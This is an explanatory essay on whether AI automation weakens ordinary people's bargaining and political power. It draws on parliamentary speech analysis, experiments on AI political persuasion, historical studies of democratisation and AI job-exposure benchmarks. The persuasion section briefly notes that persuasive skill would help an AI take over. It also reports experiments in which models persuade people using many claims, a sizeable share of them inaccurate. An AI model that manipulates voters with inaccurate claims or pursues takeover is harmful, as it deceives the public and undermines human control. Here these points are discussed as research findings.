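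The study covers about 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 that linked AI or automation to work. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on relevance 98% of the time.

Politicians are paying more attention to the subject, though still not much. Speeches about AI rose from 1.1% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.7% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that discussed work rose from 18% to 34%. So the share of all speeches that discussed both roughly tripled, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

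Of the responses politicians proposed, 55% were to invest in AI or help firms adopt it, 22% were to regulate or restrict it, and 21% were for training. Only 2.3% involved compensation, which the study defined broadly enough to include unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and a basic income. Parliaments have so far barely discussed the redistribution that this view would rely on.

Parties offer voters a choice on AI. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that assessed AI's effect on work described it as a threat, while centre-right, right and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity. Yet earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, so they may be voting for parties that want to speed up the change that threatens them. Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties.

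Politicians' speeches may not match the laws they pass, and they may talk more about compensation once more people have lost their jobs. This evidence suggests that voters could constrain AI through elections, but that most of the parties they elect want more AI.

### Mass political persuasion

If people's leverage depends on votes, skill at manipulating people may matter more than any other capability, because someone who can change how people vote doesn't need to abolish elections. On the other views, this skill hardly matters. Persuasion would also help an AI to take over, so the two thresholds are closer together for persuasion than for logistics or production.

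Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to move them towards a chosen position, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the best-performing standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

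Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but this also made them less accurate. When researchers told GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. Combining the most persuasive features would move people by an estimated 16 points, or 26 points if they initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

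Large companies would not necessarily be the only ones with this ability to persuade. Increasing the scale of training tenfold made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive. A small open model matched or beat an earlier version of GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive replies.

Votes for a candidate seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an American experiment with more than 2,300 people in which a model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

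AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a model urged some of them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. This raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The versions that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and the increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Unions and protest movements often struggle to turn agreement into action, so AI of this kind could increase associational power as well as weaken it.

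Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. No debater or other persuader in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, which suggests that it was more persuasive because it made more claims.

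However, among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation long before an election would therefore do little, so campaigns would need to reach people close to the election or repeatedly. Holding one 14-minute conversation with each of 30 million voters would take 7 million hours, or a year's work for 3,500 full-time canvassers. AI could easily supply those hours, but it could not make voters take part, and all these experiments paid people to do so.

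If rival parties all had equally persuasive AI, their efforts might partly cancel out, but they would still need fewer canvassers and volunteers. These people can now refuse to campaign for a candidate they dislike. If AI replaced them, they would lose that leverage within the organisations that are supposed to protect people whose labour no longer gives them bargaining power.

The companies that supply the AI may gain more than any party, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. They can also get people's attention more easily, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to.

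## Does political voice depend on being needed? The historical record

Votes can protect people only while they have them. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Ancient Greece also moved towards democracy for a couple of hundred years before the trend reversed. Democracy may last this time, since other social changes, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. But its short history makes it important to know why it spread when it did.

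Industrialisation is one explanation for the spread of democracy, partly because factories needed literate workers, who could strike. It also changed what elites owned. Landowners had a lot to fear from elections, because poor voters could take their land and divide it up. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. Governments also came to want ordinary men as soldiers, which made it riskier to refuse them reform. If machines did both the work and the fighting, democracy might last only from industrialisation until full automation.

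In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviews research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and asks how automation would affect each cause.

| What helped democracy | How it helped | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that reduced inequality | Elites had less to lose from redistribution | Growth may continue while a few people own the machines |
| Mass armies | Governments gave votes to the people they asked to fight | Drones could replace many soldiers |
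| Demand for educated workers | Elites gained from schools that voters also wanted | Employers may need fewer skilled people |
| Innovation | Democracies may be better at it, though studies disagree | AI could do research under any government |
| Success in war | Democracies had motivated soldiers and better weapons | Machines need no motivation |
| Good use of information | Soviet planners could not process enough of it | AI could process it for a dictator |

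Only some of these causes depend on ordinary people being needed. The review also cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, before AI had replaced many workers. So democracy can weaken for reasons other than AI replacing workers.

### When revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of why elites share power. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, begins with a country where a rich elite makes all the decisions. The elite receives a share *θ* of total income and everyone else receives the rest. A revolt would destroy a share *μ* of output permanently, and the people would then keep everything that was left. They compare 1 − *μ* with the 1 − *θ* they have now, so revolt pays if:

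*θ* > *μ*

The elite need not be the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) note that in Argentina it was at times the military.

Automating work would probably raise *θ*, because more income would go to the owners of machines. Automating security would raise *μ*, because a revolt against armed machines would be more destructive, if it could succeed at all. The table illustrates both effects with invented numbers, assuming a total output of 100.

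| What machines do | Elite's income | Output a revolt destroys | People's income without revolt | People's income after revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither work nor security | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Work only | 90 | 40 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| Security only | 50 | 95 | 50 | 5 | No |
| Both | 90 | 95 | 10 | 5 | No |

The condition does not include labour. People in this model have power because they could overthrow the elite and take what it owns, even if nobody employed them. Automating work therefore gives them a stronger motive to revolt, and they lose their power only when security is automated as well. The order matters a great deal, because elites would face a population with little to lose if machines took over most jobs before they could do police work. If security were automated first, people would already be unable to revolt by the time they lost their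 wages.

Automating work might also change *μ*, though it is hard to say in which direction. Rebels who captured a factory that ran itself could keep it running without the old managers, but an owner who could disable the machines remotely could leave the rebels with nothing useful.

### Why elites might give votes instead of money

An elite facing revolt could pay people more, but the threat of revolt comes and goes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that it is greatest when people have the least to lose by revolting, for example in a recession. Once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying them more.

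If the elite in the first row of the table is a tenth of the population, a 30% tax on everyone, with the revenue shared equally, moves 12 from the elite to the people. If a revolt is possible in half of all years and the elite pays only in those years, the people's income averages 56, less than the 60 they would get by revolting. But if they have the vote, they can impose the tax every year, even when the elite has no revolt to fear. That gives them 62, so they have no reason to revolt.

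The elite's other choice is repression. Democracy costs the elite 12 every year, or 120 over a decade. Repression is necessary only in the five dangerous years, so it is cheaper than democracy if it costs less than 24 in each. If drones and AI surveillance cut the yearly cost of repression from 30 to 10, an elite that would have granted the vote will use force instead.

Inequality makes repression more attractive to the elite. If the elite's income rose to 90, the same tax would cost it 24 a year, and it would pay up to 48 in each dangerous year to avoid democracy. Acemoglu expects democracy to emerge mainly at intermediate levels of inequality, because people in a very equal country have little to gain from revolt, and the elite in a very unequal one has too much to lose from elections. AI could raise inequality beyond this range and also make repression cheaper.

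People can lose the vote after they win it. In the 2001 model, democracy redistributes income, which gives the elite a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. People who used their last years of bargaining power to win new rights would face the same problem, and would keep those rights only if the elite still had a lot to lose by taking them away.

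### Did fear of revolution win people the vote?

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries to estimate how much nineteenth-century rulers feared revolution at home, since that fear cannot be measured directly. Revolutions abroad warned rulers and encouraged their opponents. In March 1848 the king of Denmark could follow the revolutions spreading across central Europe day by day. He promised the crowd outside his palace reforms, including wider voting rights. When Lord Grey introduced Britain's reform bill after the French revolution of 1830, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

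Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on the 16 largest. They counted an event only if two armed groups with substantial popular support had each controlled important parts of the state for at least a month. They examined the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries and the timing of voting reforms in up to 21 European countries.

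One more revolution abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75% in the western European countries, which would turn a 4% chance into about 7%. As the theory predicts, the link was stronger when the revolution was nearby and weaker in countries with high inequality.

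Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out by controlling for shocks common to all countries and for the number of prominent liberal writers from each country. They also estimated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. These results are good evidence that fear of revolt helped spread the vote in Europe, though such fear may have mattered less elsewhere.

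Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to remove Gaddafi. This is a weak objection to Aidt and Jensen's findings, because the crowd in Copenhagen mattered due to its size and the news from abroad, and gun ownership doesn't measure either of these.

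The same study gives less support to the idea that people won the vote because employers needed educated workers. Schooling, urbanisation and the size of the farm sector mostly had no clear link with voting rights. But the schooling measure recorded only whether more than 60% of children were enrolled in primary school, so it could easily have missed an effect. The theory also has a problem because, as von Knebel points out, the benefits of schooling take decades to arrive and are spread widely, so one factory owner had little reason to support mass education, let alone mass voting.

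Revolt is an unreliable source of power even today. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) looks at protests in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh between 2019 and 2024, and counts a change of regime only in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Ova's model suggests that people revolt only for about four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, because they get used to being poorer. If the fall is gradual enough, as it might be if AI replaced workers slowly through hiring freezes, they may never revolt. However, the four-to-nine-year estimate comes from studies of how quickly people's happiness recovers after their income changes, and Ova did not test it on a full set of revolts.

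### Soldiers and the vote

Governments have needed ordinary people as soldiers as well as workers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue that technology first increased the need for soldiers and then reduced it. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land, and one with millions of men would soon have starved. Trains could bring enough food for an army that size. Later, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful.

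The study covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, and a 2013 version uses 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. In that version, Onorato and colleagues found that armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century, rose by 2.1 percentage points. They found no similar jump after the French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army. After 1970 the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859, though this fall is less certain than the earlier rise because the great powers fought few wars in those years.

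This study measured armies, not voting rights, so linking the two requires other evidence. Von Knebel reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war was associated with an extra three to four percentage points of men gaining the vote, but it did not clearly affect when major reforms happened. Mass armies probably helped people win the vote, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that fear of revolution did.

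Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. More people live in democracies now than in the age of mass armies. People can therefore keep a political right for at least half a century after one of the reasons for granting it has gone. But these governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, and AI might remove those needs too.

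### What oil states can tell us

A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens, which is why Drago and Laine compared AI revenue with oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He considered three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security, and they can grow rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise.

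Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that oil countries may have differed from other countries long before anyone found oil. They followed the same countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Some results suggested that they became less authoritarian.

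Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that oil might have done little harm to democracy before the 1970s, but found that it had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies used to keep much of the profit, and that governments captured it only after the changes of the 1970s. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the government receives the money. A country full of productive AI might resemble the earlier period if private companies kept the income, and the later one if the government did.

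Norway is the usual example of an oil country that stayed democratic. All Norwegian men had the vote by 1898, some 70 years before the country's first big oil discovery. But the government still relies heavily on taxing people's pay, and the country depends on its citizens' work, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies of this kind might prove the most stable, because they would have popular support. These countries' economies also depend heavily on migrant workers, who have even fewer political rights than the citizens.

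### Protest movements and industrial workers

People can also challenge a government by refusing to cooperate with it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Most campaigns tried to remove a government or end foreign rule, and the non-violent ones were about twice as likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and that a large and varied movement is more likely to win over soldiers and officials. However, movements may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are.

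If Chenoweth and Stephan are right, automated security forces would weaken even large peaceful movements, because protesters could not persuade machines to change sides.

In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig examined which social groups took part in opposition movements between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to lead to democracy than those dominated by other groups, and the result was most reliable for industrial workers.

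This is the closest thing to direct evidence that workers' position in the economy gives them political power, but it doesn't separate the effect of their work's value from the effect of how easily they can organise. Factory workers could stop production, but they also lived near one another and had unions, often with links to political parties. Peasants grew the food everyone depended on, but they lacked unions and didn't live close together in cities. If organisation explains most of the difference between the two groups, people without jobs might still be able to win political change, though they would need somewhere other than work to meet and build trust.

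### Slaves and serfs

Slavery is the strongest evidence that being needed is not enough to give people a political voice. Plantation owners depended completely on their slaves' work, so they used force to make them work and to stop them from leaving.

The vote may not protect people even when others badly want their labour. Acemoglu's lecture describes how Black men in the American South gained freedom and the vote after the Civil War, but landowners still kept Black workers poor and repressed. In the accompanying model, landowners earn more from their land when they can repress workers, so they invest in political influence to keep doing so. They invest more when workers gain the vote. In the simplest version of the model, this extra investment exactly cancels out the effect of the vote, so repression is as likely in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Democracy does make repression less likely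 if the law limits what landowners can do.

In this model, landowners also spend more on influence when repression is more profitable, so machines that did all the farm work would remove their reason to repress workers. But a small elite spends more on influence than a large one, because each member gets a bigger share of the gains. If a few companies owned most of the machines, they would find it easier to work together against voters, for example to keep their taxes low.

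The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce across the continent. Over the following centuries serfdom died out in England and much of western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe imposed it more harshly. The economist Evsey Domar explained the eastern result in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Where land is plentiful, peasants can leave and farm for themselves, so a landlord who wants to live off their work has to stop them from leaving. Domar knew that this did not explain England, where labour was scarce too.

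The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome. Western villages had a long tradition of acting together against their lords, while eastern villages were less well organised. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed that labour scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. It makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers gain more from force, but it can also give workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to hold.

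Suppose a lord can hire a peasant for 8, or force one to work for 10, with 5 going to food and 5 to guards. The lord hires. A plague then raises the wage to 14, so force becomes cheaper. But if a nearby town takes in runaways and the cost of guards rises to 10, force costs 15 and the lord keeps hiring. The peasant's work is equally valuable with or without the town, so the lord's choice after the plague depends on whether the peasant can get away.

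Modern workers in scarce jobs face a milder version of this when the state limits their right to strike, as the court did with Rotterdam's lashers.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

Being needed is not enough to give people political voice. Slaves, serfs and migrant workers in the Gulf have all done essential work without having a political voice. People must also be able to withhold their work. This requires that they can leave or organise, and that force is too expensive or unreliable to stop them.

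A particular group can also have a political voice without being needed. Retired people vote, and so do young men whom no army wants to conscript. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a whole population could win the vote without doing any useful work if it could still threaten to revolt, but there is no clear historical example of this. No government has yet been able to do without most of its people's work, taxes and military service at the same time. Even oil states have needed large numbers of workers, although many came from abroad.

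The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that rulers have tended to share power when refusing would be worse for them than agreeing, and that their need for people's work has been one of several things that made refusing worse. If so, AI that replaced workers would weaken people's political position but might not destroy it, while AI that also replaced soldiers and police would remove people's main source of leverage other than strikes. Existing rights could last for decades after that, as voting rights outlasted conscription, but there would be less to stop a government that wanted to take them away.

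Better evidence would separate the effect of needing labour from the other causes. Researchers could compare farming regions where machines replaced most workers quickly with similar regions where they did so slowly. If being needed matters by itself, the displaced workers should have lost public spending and political influence even where they kept the vote and the police gained no new powers. Researchers could also study democracies that discovered oil, separating those that kept taxing wages from those that stopped.

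AI may provide the hardest test of whether political voice depends on work. Several democracies could come to earn most of their revenue from machines while people still staff the army and the police. If voters there remain as influential as before for a generation, it will be hard to argue that their voice depends on work. If they lose influence while voters in similar countries that still tax wages keep theirs, the dependence will be hard to deny.

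## How much of each kind of work can AI do now?

AI can now do at least part of most administrative work. It can do much less of the hands-on work in production and logistics, and nobody has good figures for security work. These estimates come mostly from exposure studies, which score one task at a time, and from tests that compare AI's finished work with a professional's.

### How exposure studies work

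Most exposure studies follow the method of *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. As in the Anthropic comparison described earlier, a task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed extra software, and 0 if it could not do it even then.

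A job's exposure is the weighted average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. Suppose a billing clerk has four equally important tasks. Answering customers' emails scores 1. Entering invoices and chasing late payments score 0.5 each, because the model would need a link to the firm's accounts. Sorting paper post scores 0. The clerk's exposure is 0.5.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% had at least half. The raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and they were judging the models of early 2023. Later research still uses these scores. Anthropic, for example, used them for its figure of 94% for computer and mathematical jobs.

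Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi repeated the exercise with seven newer models in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). They gave the models recent news and research about each task and told them to base the score on whatever part of it takes up most of the time, so that AI's help with a minor step would not count. Court reporters' exposure fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals' rose from 0.53 to 0.86. After adjusting the scores to fit recorded use of Claude, they put 30 million American workers, or 23%, in jobs with exposure above 0.5, compared with 36 million under the 2023 scores.

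Both totals depend heavily on how much credit a task gets for software that does not exist yet. The new total falls to 8.6 million workers with no credit and rises to 45 million with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which amount of credit is right.

### Handing a task over

If AI only speeds up a task, a worker still has to do it. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) therefore asked how much of each task a worker could delegate to an AI agent with web access and office software but no robot body. Two Claude models sorted 18,796 tasks into four levels: AI is of no real use, AI helps, AI does substantial steps alone, or AI does the whole task.

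Weighted by employment in 146 countries, tasks on the top two levels make up 35.2% of working time, but tasks that AI could do entirely make up only 2.5%. In the other tasks on those two levels, a person still has to do or check something essential, and could refuse to do so.

Human raters chose the same level as the models for 71% of a sample of 300 tasks. The choice of model matters more, since the world total would have been 35% with one of the two models and 51% with the other. Complete handover was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about 12 minutes. Anthropic similarly found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

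The scores differ more within the four task bundles than between them:

| Bundle | Desk work AI could at least partly take over | Hands-on work AI could at least partly take over |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Clerical workers 78%, payroll clerks 100% | Little hands-on work to score |
| Engineering and production | Professionals, including engineers, 70%; production clerks 100% | Machine operators 18%, craft workers 17% |
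| Logistics | Transport clerks 100% | Operators, including drivers, 18%; labourers and similar workers 12% |
| Security | No separate figure | No figure for armed forces; police fall within service and sales, 40% |

Payroll clerks and transport clerks both score 100%, but AI could do the whole task without a person for only 16% of payroll clerks' work and 8% of transport clerks' work.

In office jobs, the most common obstacle is that AI lacks access to the necessary systems or data, which employers can often fix by granting permission. Overcoming physical obstacles, which affect 86% of machine operators' work, requires robots. Legal responsibility is an obstacle for 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerical work, which means few clerks could rely on the kind of signature requirement discussed earlier.

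Security is the bundle we know least about. O\*NET has no tasks for the armed forces, so Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño left them out. Police are hard to assess because they are counted in a group that consists mostly of shop assistants, carers and other service workers. Mouchel and colleagues found that protective services, office work and health care were among the groups whose exposure fell furthest below the 2023 estimates.

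### What people use AI for

Anthropic counts a task as covered only if people already use Claude for it at work, and gives full credit only when they leave the task to Claude. By this measure, AI covers 75% of computer programmers' work and 67% of data entry. It covers none of the work done by 30% of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders.

The measure excludes any task that the 2023 study rated as unexposed, even if people now use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues warn that the measure is therefore not an independent check on that study.

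Workers report that AI can do more than these usage records suggest. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and few worked in transport or construction. People with at least 15 years' experience gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks AI can already do than beginners did, by about 10 percentage points. Many who named tasks AI would never do said it lacked the necessary judgement and knowledge of the situation.

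### Tests of finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can produce work as good as an expert's. Its tasks are based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They cover 44 occupations in nine sectors, including shipping clerks, production supervisors and police supervisors as well as office professions. Graders compare the AI's work with an expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

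The best model in the first results scored 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert 84.9% of the time. But a high score does not mean that AI could run a police station, because writing a report is only part of a police supervisor's job.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. According to The Decoder, 358 freelancers supplied the 240 projects, which were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human graders compare each agent's work with what a paid professional produced. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

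When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models may explain part of that rise. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, about twice that of its closest rivals.

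GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. One likely reason is that a single serious fault can make an entire project unacceptable to the client.

An automation rate well below 100% can weaken freelancers' bargaining power. Suppose a client has 100 projects that freelancers would do for $600 each, and trying AI on one and checking the result costs $60. If the client tries AI first on each project and hires a freelancer when it fails, the total cost at a 2.5% success rate is $64,500, more than the $60,000 for using only freelancers. At a 41% success rate, the total is $41,400. The client still hires freelancers for 59 projects, but could refuse a much larger share of their demands.

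AI is also improving at linked office tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 41.4% for the company's new model, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon later scored 53.9%. These results matter more for administration than for logistics, which still needs people to do physical work.

### When might AI outperform leading professionals?

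The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that could do better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100.

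Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. It also predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached just over three hours. This is one reason to think the forecasts may be too slow, though progress on software tasks need not carry over to every profession.

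This milestone is also a poor guide to when people would lose leverage. A single hard-to-automate profession could delay it for years after AI had replaced most office workers. But AI that cost five times as much as a person could meet the definition without giving most employers a useful alternative to their staff.

### Why exposure does not measure leverage

Exposure studies weight tasks by how much time they take or how important they are within a job, and jobs by how many people do them or how much those people earn. Neither weighting measures what would happen if those people stopped working. The 700 lashers who closed Rotterdam's container terminals would be about one in every 3.3 million workers in the index of 146 countries, so AI could replace all of them without visibly changing the world total.

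The same problem occurs within a job. A task that takes one hour a year is about one two-thousandth of a full-time worker's time. If the worker spends that hour restarting a power station after a blackout, the station would still need that person even if AI could do everything else. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, similarly criticizes exposure scores for recording whether a machine can do a task but not which function the person supplies. An accountant may spend most of the day preparing figures, but the employer may depend on the accountant mainly to notice when the figures are wrong.

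Saving time can also remove most of the leverage from a partial strike without weakening a complete one. Suppose AI halves the time each task in an office takes. If half the staff strike, the other half can now do all the work, but if everyone strikes, the office still stops. The exposure score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference in leverage.

Software that takes years to install is little help to an employer in a short strike but can help a lot in talks over a long contract, so the half credit that Eloundou and colleagues give to tasks that need additional software fits neither situation. Exposure scores also ignore how easily an employer could hire other people.

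Exposure studies cover jobs, so they leave out people's power to vote, to rebel or, as soldiers, to refuse orders. They also leave out people's role as taxpayers, though researchers could estimate how much tax comes from exposed work. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted exposure scores average 0.42 for the best-paid fifth of American workers and 0.09 for the worst-paid fifth. Because high earners pay more income tax, exposed work probably accounts for a larger share of income tax than of employment.

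### What would a stoppage cost?

A better measure would be how much others would lose, even with the best substitutes they could find, if everyone in a group stopped cooperating at once. Researchers would estimate this loss after a day, a month and a year, because it can grow as stocks run out and shrink as employers find replacements.

Suppose an office can stop work for 20 days before anyone suffers, and each further day costs 50. AI could do enough of the work to cut the daily loss to 10. The total loss then depends on when the AI is ready:

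| | After a day | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 500 | 17,250 |
| AI ready after 30 days | 0 | 500 | 3,850 |
| AI already installed | 0 | 100 | 3,450 |

AI that takes 30 days to install does not weaken a month-long strike, but it removes more than three-quarters of the cost of a year-long one. The last two rows would have the same exposure score.

Payroll clerks score 100% on Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index, and hand launderers score 0%. Nobody has measured how much would be lost if either group stopped working.

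| After | If all payroll clerks stopped | If all hand launderers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Little happens unless it is payday | Laundry piles up |
| A month | Many people are paid late or wrongly | Customers use washing machines or other workers |
| A year | Employers have found other staff, outside firms or AI | Most customers have got used to the alternatives |

A strike by payroll clerks could do serious harm within a month if employers had no AI ready. Once employers had installed it and given it access to their accounts, a strike might cause only errors and delays. AI agents pose little threat to hand launderers, who nevertheless have little leverage because customers already have washing machines and other people can learn the work quickly. Workers with low exposure scores can therefore still have little bargaining power, though AI is not yet the reason.

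Withdrawal cost can also apply to people outside ordinary jobs. Soldiers who refuse orders for one day may decide whether a coup succeeds. Taxpayers would hardly affect a government by paying a day late, but most governments would be in serious trouble if taxpayers paid nothing for a year.

Past strikes would provide some of the data, but workers tend to strike when they expect to do the most damage, and employers often stockpile goods beforehand. Employers could learn more from drills in which staff stayed away for a day while managers and AI tried to do their work. A day would be too short to reveal slow failures, such as machines that need repair or mistakes that nobody notices until the annual accounts. Employers might also keep the results to themselves, since a failed drill would help their workers in the next pay talks.

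## Does automation weaken workers before it replaces them?

In the bargaining example at the start, pay fell by nearly two-thirds although the firm replaced nobody. In practice, pay may not respond so quickly. Contracts, custom and fear of upsetting staff can keep wages steady after a suitable machine comes on the market, in which case workers lose nothing until their employer installs it. AI can already do many tasks that employers still give to people, so it matters a great deal whether pay usually falls when employers can buy the machine or only when they install it.

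### The threat of a robot

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) adds the threat of automation to a model of booms and recessions. In the model, a firm with a vacancy can hire a person or adopt a robot, and its threat to adopt the robot grows stronger in a boom.

Suppose a worker brings in 100 for a firm in a slump and 120 in a boom, and could earn 40 elsewhere in the slump and 60 in the boom. If the firm has no alternative and they split the gain equally, pay rises from 70 to 90. If the firm could make 20 in the boom with a robot instead, pay rises only to 80. The firm then keeps 40 instead of 30, so it has more reason to advertise jobs, even though the people who fill them get less. This helps the model in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) reproduce the puzzling fact that unemployment and vacancies fluctuate much more than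 wages do. Leduc and Liu also concluded that automation contributed substantially to the fall in labour's share of American income. But other causes of sluggish wages could produce the same patterns.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American wage data and an index of how easily machines could do each job to test whether the threat of automation lowers wages. Jobs that were easier to automate paid less, even where the machines had not been adopted, and experience raised pay by less in those jobs. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because their members had more to lose. The study is unpublished, and jobs that are easy to automate may pay less for other reasons, such as being easy to learn.

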